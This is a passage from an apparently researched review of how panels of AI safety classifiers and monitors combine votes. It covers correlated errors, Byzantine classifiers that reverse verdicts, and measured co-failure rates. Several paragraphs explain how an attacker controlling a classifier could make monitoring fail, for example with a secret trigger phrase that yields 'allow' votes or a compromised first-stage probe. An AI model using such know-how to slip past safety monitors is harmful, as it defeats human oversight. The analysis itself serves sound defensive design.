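The basic method assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If all the classifiers miss the same kind of attack, they vote unanimously to allow it, so the method counts those inputs as harmless and its estimated miss rates are too low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the method with language models as judges. It did worse than a plain majority vote on one of four datasets, which the paper attributes to strongly correlated judges. Miss rates are also hard to estimate when harm is rare, because a million requests may contain only a thousand harmful ones.

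*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* presents a simpler method, which compares each detector with the combined decision of all the others and counts how often they differ. The method is easy to run on live traffic, but it too treats a shared error as a correct answer.

### Sensors that lie

A traitor can make its error rates worse on purpose. The closest established theory is distributed detection with Byzantine sensors, in which many sensors, some controlled by an attacker, send verdicts to a "fusion center", the equivalent of the aggregator. Vempaty, Tong and Varshney (2013) review this work in *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* and contrast it with the generals' problem. The generals must agree among themselves, which they can guarantee only if fewer than a third are traitors, whereas the fusion center decides alone and must infer the truth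 from reports, some of which are falsified.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, calculate when this becomes impossible. Suppose a fraction *α* of the classifiers reverse every verdict they reach, and the aggregator does not know which ones. A vote picked at random is then "block" with probability

(1 − *α*)*d* + *α*(1 − *d*) for a harmful input, and

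(1 − *α*)*a* + *α*(1 − *a*) for a harmless one.

The difference between the two is (1 − 2*α*)(*d* − *a*). It shrinks as *α* grows and is zero when *α* is one half. The votes are then equally likely whether the input is harmful or not, so the aggregator could do just as well with the base rate alone. Kailkhura and colleagues proved that one half is the smallest fraction of traitors that can make the votes uninformative in their model. Traitors that reverse only some of their verdicts would have to make up more than half of the classifiers to do the same.

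Fewer traitors still do damage. These are the results for the earlier panel of five if one classifier reverses all its verdicts:

| Rule | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 99.99% | 98% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.7% | 7.6% |
| 3-of-5 | 95.3% | 0.23% |
| 4-of-5 | 68.5% | 0.003% |

A quorum of four still preserves agreement here, but if blocking an input requires four "block" votes, the Byzantine classifier raises the share of harmful inputs missed from 8% to 31%.

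If an attacker does not know the aggregator's rule and wants to cause as many wrong votes as possible, the best strategy under Kailkhura and colleagues' formulas depends on the base rate and is not always to reverse every verdict. With one harmful input in a thousand and the error rates above, the traitor should always vote "block", because nearly all inputs are harmless and "block" is the wrong vote on those. An attacker who wants help with a weapon would instead have the traitor vote "allow". The formulas weight all errors equally, so an operator worried mainly about misses should not treat the optimal attack they give as the worst case.

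A traitor that reverses every verdict is also useful to an aggregator that has identified it. In Chair and Varshney's rule, its vote to block multiplies the odds that the input is harmful by 0.1/0.98, which makes harm look less likely. Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, studied radios that jointly detect whether a frequency is free. To exclude attackers, they proposed counting how often each radio differs from the final decision and removing those that exceed a limit. They found that no scheme based on reputation helps above a certain fraction of attackers. If half the classifiers on a panel reverse their verdicts, the two halves mirror each other, so the votes alone do not show which half is honest. An operator could find out by adding a few inputs whose correct labels it knows.

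These results depend on what the attacker knows. Rawat and colleagues assumed that a traitor knows only its own sensor's reading. Earlier work by Marano and colleagues, as described by Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, assumed that traitors know the truth. With the error rates above, such traitors could make the votes uninformative with 47% of the panel instead of 50%. The person who wrote a harmful request knows that it is harmful. If that person also controls a classifier, they could include a secret phrase in the request that triggers an "allow" vote. The classifier could judge everything else honestly and keep an excellent reputation.

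Nadendla and colleagues also found that an attacker must control more of the sensors when their reports are finer. If each sensor sends one of *m* possible symbols, the attacker needs a fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of the sensors to leave the fusion center with no information. This is half for a two-way verdict, three-quarters for four levels and 99.6% for 256. The result assumes, however, that the attacker does not know the thresholds that give the symbols their meaning. An attacker who controls classifiers on a panel knows that a high score means "harmful". If the attacker also knows how scores are usually distributed, they can replace scores typical of harmful inputs with scores typical of harmless ones, and the reverse, so controlling half the panel is again enough.

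### How Anthropic combines its classifiers

Anthropic's production system adds scores instead of counting verdicts. In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the probe sends exchanges above a low threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then computes

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier),

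and refuses if *z* is too high. Each *z* on the right is a logit, the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) for a score *s* between 0 and 1.

This is close to Chair and Varshney's rule. If a score is a well-calibrated probability, its logit is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on the base rate, so adding logits adds up the evidence. Averaging them instead only changes the threshold. Scores also preserve information that verdicts lose. If the probe gives 0.9 and the classifier 0.4, a vote at a threshold of 0.5 is tied, but combining the weighted logits gives a score of about 0.74. Anthropic sets its threshold to meet a target refusal rate, whereas in the theory the threshold depends on the base rate and how bad each type of error is.

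The first stage works more like a 2-of-2 rule. If the probe's score stays below its low threshold, the larger classifier never receives the exchange and so cannot correct a miss. This saves a great deal of computation, but it would be a poor design against a traitor, since an attacker who controlled the probe could let anything through. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast first classifier only determines whether the content is about biology.

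Testers found one serious bypass of Anthropic's system in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four systems in the paper. On a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same data, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights did almost as well. Pairing the Haiku classifier with a second, smaller language model helped only modestly. The scores of those two models were more strongly correlated than those of the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the second model added less new evidence.

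## What does a shared cause of error do to the guarantee?

A Byzantine protocol guarantees its result only if there are at most *f* faults. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, argue that such a guarantee holds only with some probability, since any number of machines can fail at once. For a panel of classifiers, it depends on how likely more than *f* of them are to be wrong about the same input. A shared cause of error can make this many times more likely without changing any single classifier's error rate.

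Below, a wrong verdict counts as a fault even if the classifier follows the protocol. The examples are about misses, but the same formulas apply to false alarms.

### Seven classifiers and one common cause

Suppose a panel of seven classifiers tolerates two faults, and each classifier misses 5% of harmful inputs. If the misses are independent, the probability that three or more classifiers are wrong is

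1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.004,

or about 0.4%.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful inputs use a disguise that fools all seven classifiers. If each classifier still misses 5% of harmful inputs overall, it must miss about 3.1% of the rest. More than two classifiers are then wrong on about 2.1% of harmful inputs, over five times as many as before. An operator who tested each classifier separately would measure a 5% miss rate in both cases.

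Enlarging the panel helps only against the independent errors:

| Classifiers | Faults tolerated | Limit exceeded, independent errors | Limit exceeded, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the 2% either. A 1-of-7 rule, which blocks an input if any classifier flags it, would miss less than one harmful input in a billion if errors were independent. With the common cause it misses 2%, because no classifier flags those inputs. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote, or any other rule that selects one of the members' answers, cannot be right when every member is wrong. The accuracy of such rules therefore cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong.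 An aggregator that adds up scores is not strictly bound by this cap, since several scores just below the threshold may together justify a block.

Shared errors are a disadvantage here because each classifier is usually right. But at a miss rate of 46%, the lowest average that Faulkner and colleagues found on attack data, seven independent classifiers would exceed the limit of two errors on 70% of harmful inputs and seven identical ones on 46%, so neither panel would be much use.

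### The joint miss rate of two classifiers

For two classifiers, a single formula connects the individual miss rates, the error correlation and the joint miss rate. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first classifier misses a harmful input and 0 when it does not, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their variances are *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate *J*, and the covariance of the two errors is *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. The error correlation *r* is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Solving for *J* gives

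*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the common-cause example, *r* is about 0.39. For any two of the seven classifiers, 2.1% of harmful inputs get past both, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to safeguards around a language model. They point out that the formula holds only if both safeguards judge the same input. If the first rewrites the prompt before passing it on, the second judges a different input.

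*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains that a low correlation between classifiers' errors is worth less than it seems if it comes with a higher miss rate. Suppose an operator has a classifier that misses 5% and wants to add a second. If the second also misses 5% and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, the joint miss rate is 1.7%. If it misses 20% with a correlation of only 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.9%.

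Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate must satisfy

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The share of attacks that two classifiers both miss can't exceed the better classifier's miss rate. If their miss rates add up to more than 100%, they must miss some of the same attacks. For example, if one misses 46% of attacks and the other misses 59%, the share that both miss is between 5% and 46%. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can reach 5% if they are not.

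At that upper limit the correlation is only 0.69, even though the first classifier also makes every error the second makes. The correlation can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing correlations between pairs with different error rates without first adjusting for this maximum.

A similar bound holds for larger panels. If *n* classifiers each miss a share *p* of harmful inputs, they produce *np* wrong verdicts per harmful input on average. Every input that exceeds the limit has at least *f* + 1 wrong verdicts, so the share of such inputs is at most *np*/(*f* + 1). For the panel of seven this is 0.35/3, or 11.7%, which the panel reaches if every input that any classifier misses is missed by exactly three. The share is zero if no more than two classifiers ever err together, so individual miss rates of 5% are compatible with any share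 from 0% to 11.7%.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Classifiers may make related errors even when their developers train them separately, without sharing code or data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that jurors who never influence one another make unrelated errors, because they can still respond to the same misleading evidence.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Applied to classifiers, their model starts from all the classifiers that developers might have built for a task. The difficulty *θ*(*x*) of a harmful input *x* is the share of these that would miss it. If an operator picks two at random, both miss *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². For that one input their errors are independent. Over all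 harmful inputs, however, the joint miss rate is the average of *θ*², and

average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

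The effect is larger when a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Suppose the difficulty is 1% for nine-tenths of harmful inputs and 41% for the remaining tenth. The average miss rate is again 5%, but two classifiers both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%. In a panel of seven, more than two are wrong on 6.0% of harmful inputs, nearly three times the figure in the common-cause example, although the error correlation is lower (0.30). With 31 classifiers, more than ten are wrong on 7.9%. The larger panel does worse because on hard inputs 41% of classifiers are wrong on average, which is above the one-third limit, and a large panel seldom strays far from its average.

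A trusted aggregator that takes a majority vote fails only when at least half of the classifiers are wrong. In this example, its miss rate falls from 3.1% with seven classifiers to 1.5% with 31. Adding classifiers would raise the miss rate if the hard inputs had a difficulty above one half. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which the majority is most reliable with seven versions and becomes less reliable as more are added.

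The encyclopedia describes this dilemma for juries. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent, but restoring one condition can violate the other. If one considers only cases with the same misleading evidence, the voters' errors may become independent, but each voter may then be more likely wrong than right.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how far assuming independence can mislead a designer. They assumed programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, with all programs correct on about 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, the vote reduced it by about two, and getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions. They chose the distribution of difficulty themselves, since nobody had measured one, so these numbers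 illustrate the effect but are not an estimate of its size in real software.

### Classifiers with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team draws from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams build by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function. For one classifier built by method A and one by method B,

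*J* = (average of *θ*_A)(average of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method A's hard tenth consists of requests in rare languages, method B's consists of riddles, and the difficulties are otherwise the same as before. Then 0.09% of harmful inputs get past both an A classifier and a B classifier, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent and 1.7% for two classifiers built by method A.

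Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and suggest that the result may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. The weaker claim that mixing methods helps is easier to defend. Since 2*θ*_A*θ*_B never exceeds *θ*_A² + *θ*_B², a mixed pair's joint miss rate is at most the average of the rates for a pair built entirely by A and a pair built entirely by B. It can still be higher than the rate for the better of those two pairs, for example if B is much less reliable than A.

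These results are averages over the classifiers that each method might produce. A particular pair may overlap more or less than the average for its methods, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that designers have to measure the dependence in the system they built.

### How many votes is a correlated panel worth?

A common summary of error correlation is the effective number of votes. If every classifier's error has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the average of *n* errors has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent classifiers it would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

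*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*. In the common-cause example, seven classifiers are worth about 2.1 votes and 31 are worth about 2.5. Adding more classifiers with the same correlation would never bring the total above 2.6.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculated a figure of 2.2 votes for nine language models, and got almost the same answer using a second method that does not need this assumption. The average correlation may be a poorer summary when only some of the classifiers are closely related.

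The effective number also does not measure accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) used panels of language models to check product labels for online shops. It calculated that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation in the number of errors, and even a modest reduction can make a panel better than its best member.

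The more serious omission for safety decisions is how the errors group together. The seven classifiers in the common-cause example are worth 2.1 votes, and the seven in the example where a tenth of inputs are hard are worth 2.5. The second panel scores better but exceeds the limit of two wrong verdicts almost three times as often. Treating the first panel as two independent classifiers would also understate how often every classifier misses the same harmful input. Two independent classifiers would both miss 0.25% of harmful inputs, while the seven in the panel together miss 2%.

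### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the co-failure rate

Eckhardt and Lee already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Chen gives a short proof that even complete information about every pair of programs is not enough to do so. The table shows two panels of three classifiers, A, B and C, and four equally common kinds of harmful input.

| Kind of input | Who misses it in the first panel | Who misses it in the second panel |
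|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both panels, each classifier misses half of the inputs, and each pair misses a quarter of them together. Independent errors would give the same rate for a pair (½ × ½), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three classifiers in the first panel never all miss the same input, while those in the second all miss a quarter of the inputs together. If the three errors were fully independent, all three classifiers would miss an eighth of the inputs together.

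The best voting rule also differs between the two panels. In the first panel, a 1-of-3 rule misses no inputs, while a majority vote misses three-quarters of them. In the second panel, both rules miss a quarter.

The result does not depend on the error rate of one half, which was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose only a tenth of harmful inputs follow the table and all three classifiers catch the rest. Each classifier then misses 5%, and every pair has a correlation of 0.47. The co-failure rate is still zero in the first panel, and it is 2.5% in the second. A majority vote in the first panel misses 7.5%, which is worse than any one of its classifiers alone. Littlewood and colleagues warn that in 2-out-of-3 systems, versions built by different methods can do worse than three copies of one version.

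An operator who wants the co-failure rate therefore has to count the inputs on which all classifiers fail. Finding how often a Byzantine limit is exceeded requires counting the inputs on which more than *f* classifiers fail.

### Which part of the guarantee survives

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme for language models, rightly warns that it is unsafe to assume models from the same family fail independently. It also states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance makes this assumption, but the theorem itself does not. With seven replicas and quorums of five, the conditions Frank and colleagues give for PBFT to be safe require only that fewer than 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 replicas be Byzantine, whatever the cause.

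If a protocol tolerates *f* Byzantine faults and satisfies strong validity, the group must choose the right verdict whenever at most *f* classifiers misjudge the input or break the protocol, because all the others start with the right verdict. The group's error rate is therefore at most the probability that more than *f* classifiers fail in either way. Correlation between these failures changes that probability but does not invalidate the proof.

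Castro and Liskov's assumption that replicas fail independently affects only whether the limit of *f* faulty replicas is realistic. Frank and colleagues calculate that if each of seven replicas fails independently with probability 1%, PBFT stays within its limits 99.997% of the time. They acknowledge that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If one flaw disabled all seven replicas 0.1% of the time, and each still failed 1% of the time overall, the figure would fall to about 99.9%, making PBFT roughly thirty times as likely to exceed its limits.

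Some protocols replace the number *f* with a list of the groups that may fail together. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) gives an example with four nodes, in which the only possible failures are node 1 alone, node 2 alone, or either or both of nodes 3 and 4. An operator could use such a list for two classifiers built from the same base model. The argument about three parties and one traitor still applies, so Byzantine agreement is impossible without signatures if three groups on the list together include everyone, as they do in this example. Adding a fifth classifier that fails only on its own would remove that obstacle, whereas a protocol that tolerates any two faults needs seven classifiers. But if one disguise can fool the whole panel, the list has to include the whole panel as one group, and no protocol can guarantee the right verdict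 when every classifier is wrong.

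## How often do separately trained models fail together?

Individual error rates don't determine how often several classifiers will fail together, so someone has to measure it. The best-known early measurement was of ordinary computer programs. Later studies cover language models that answer questions or act as judges, and one covers models that decide whether to allow an action. In all of them, the programs or models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though combining them sometimes still helped.

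### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

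Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if failures had been independent, a figure that follows from the paper's test statistic. Two programs from different universities failed together on 325 inputs; independent failures would have produced about two such inputs. Another program failed 71 times, and each time the same two programs from the other university also failed, so a majority vote among those three would not have prevented any of these failures.

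Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. But Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

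Voting still reduced failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three, roughly an 18-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%, a reduction of more than 600-fold. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, and a Byzantine protocol with 27 members can tolerate eight faults, but few operators would run 27 classifiers.

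Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had written a small program without a disciplined process, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and that its 64-page specification left the programmers little room to differ.

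This account of the dispute comes from one side. But Knight and Leveson also report that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, tested 20 new programs and reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The critics' claim that a stricter process would reduce coincident failures remained untested. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software has to be extremely reliable.

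In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs in all three languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

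Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this strong evidence for N-version programming, but the averages overstate the benefit of voting because one bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program failed only 173 times. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. Voting worked well when one program was unreliable, but it could not correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

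*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote of five achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent.

### Do language models choose the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. HuggingFace's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the paper took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

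| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes. On Helm, expected agreement rose from about 60% to 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

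An operator needs to know how often two safety classifiers are both wrong about the same harmful request. The rate at which they agree when both are wrong doesn't measure this. It is always 100%, because both classifiers must have allowed the request to be wrong about it.

### How often is a whole panel wrong?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the earlier estimate of 2.2 effective votes, measured this more directly. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, the most common answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

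The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also simulated independent votes by models with the same error rates, and the majority was then right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On two further datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

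Weighting the models by accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent votes, even with access to the correct answers. Chair and Varshney's rule may also help little, since its weights are optimal only if errors are independent.

Chen measured how often much larger groups of models all fail together. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from a mathematics benchmark. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so Chen's theoretical warning about relying on pairwise correlations also matters in practice.

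On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, Chen found that all 52 models were never wrong together on any of 130 questions, which suggests a true rate below about 3%. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without showing the options, all the models got the same ten wrong (12.7%). One likely reason for the difference is that when dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one will often pick the right answer by luck.

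Classifiers choose between only two options, allow or block, so lucky guesses should make it rarer for a large panel to be unanimously wrong. But a single lucky vote is enough to block a harmful request only under a 1-of-*n* rule, and the same guessing would also block harmless requests. Having few options doesn't reliably prevent unanimous errors either, since the nine judges chose among only three answers and all nine were wrong together on 5% of the pairs.

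### Does it help to choose models from different families?

deVadoss and Artzt recommend models from different vendors. Kim and colleagues found some support for this. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, much less than the effect of accuracy.

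Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept a false claim, which is closer to two classifiers missing the same harmful request. They used 15 open models from five families and true-or-false claims from five datasets. Their main comparison used two types of probe that read a verdict from a model's internal activations, rather than the models' written answers.

| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both accepted |
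|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probe types, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. One reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors, and the rest came from individual error rates. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left out those two models, the shared error rate with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

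Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator will learn more by testing the models it plans to use than by checking which companies made them.

### When combining models helps

Voting can reduce accuracy if some members are much weaker than others. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. The majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less on an easier set. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one that was right.

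Chen then compared models of similar accuracy. Combining three answers from different models beat using three from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 random divisions of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across different models and 0.80 across repeated answers from the same model. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

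This supports deVadoss and Artzt's preference for different models over several copies of one, provided that the models are about equally good. Their example for AI assistants uses three instances of one model, the kind of panel that did worse here. But the gain from using different models was only two or three points, far less than Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters.

### Measurements closer to safety classifiers

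The setup most like a panel of safety classifiers is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which studies "gates" that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and can stop it. On 560 harmful actions, the paper tested four language models as judges and a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the gates.

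Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a judge with one from another vendor showed no clear advantage. The rules, which match text patterns, missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. The rules seem to fail on different actions than a language model does, although Yang stresses that the data do not establish independence. The rules' developers had also tuned them on part of the test set, and the rules missed 53% on a collection from a domain they were not designed for.

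Yang's published counts are detailed enough to work out how the four judges would have performed under different voting rules:

| Rule | Misses if errors were independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-4 | 0.003% | 0.9% |
| 2-of-4 | 0.25% | 4.6% |
| 3-of-4 | 4.7% | 12.7% |

The last row also shows how often at least two of the four judges were wrong. A Byzantine protocol with four members tolerates only one fault, so this panel would have exceeded its limit on one in eight harmful actions.

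The judges could also answer "review", which refers the action to a human, and the table counts this as "block". Counted this way, the best judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions, less than the panel missed under the 2-of-4 rule. But this judge answered "review" on 47 harmful actions. If no human is available and those actions go ahead, the judge misses 9.8% and the 2-of-4 rule misses 7.3%. So whether the panel beats its best member depends on what happens to the actions that a judge refers.

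Improving one member may also fail to improve the group. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set alone missed a fifth fewer harmful actions, but the rule set combined with any three of the judges missed the same ones as before. The judges had already caught the actions that the new rules detected.

Yang's judges were general models given instructions, not classifiers trained for safety. A search found no published figure for how often named safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, miss the same harmful inputs in ordinary use. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) may provide the data to calculate one, since it ran six general models and four dedicated safety classifiers on the same items from seven benchmarks and released every verdict. The paper reports individual error rates, which differ widely. One general model flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones,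 while another flagged 10% and missed 54%. At most 8% of harmful items can get past both models, but only because the first flags almost everything.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between safety classifiers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the other pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. These scores do not measure how often two classifiers are wrong together, because two classifiers can also agree when both are right.

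The results on questions and judging therefore suggest that safety classifiers will share errors, but they can't be used to calculate how often the members of a particular panel will fail together. Many of the test items were difficult or ambiguous, while most ordinary requests are easy. The ratio of actual joint misses to those expected if errors were independent also depends on the error rate. Yang's two judges missed the same action about five times as often as independence predicts, with an error correlation of 0.43. If two classifiers had the same correlation but each missed only 1% of harmful requests, they would miss 0.44% of them together, which is 44 times the rate independence predicts. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same when classifiers are this accurate.

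### Why models share errors

Shared training data is a plausible cause, because developers use much of the same public text. If that text contains little about a rare language or a new drug, models from several companies may all handle it badly. The evidence is indirect, since these studies compared finished models without varying only the training data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, which shows how hard it can be for a customer to tell whether models are separate.

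It is easier to check whether classifiers share a base model when developers disclose which one they used. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 was further trained from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Aegis-Guard from the original Llama Guard. ShieldGemma builds on Google's Gemma 2 and WildGuard on a model from Mistral. A panel of Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard would therefore contain two related models. Related models can still behave differently after further training. On posts from the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Llama Guard often passed insults and nudity that Llama 4, from the same family, flagged under the platform's rules.

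If several developers train on the same labelled examples, their classifiers can learn the same mistakes. Wrong labels in a test set can also make correct classifiers appear to fail together. *GLiGuard* (2026) traced a substantial share of one safety classifier's apparent errors to labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. Automatic grading can also make correct answers look wrong. An early version of Chen's grading program misread long answers and understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, but Chen corrected the error before publishing the results.

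Using a language model to label the test set can hide shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An operator who labels test requests with a model related to its classifiers may therefore underestimate how often those classifiers all fail together.

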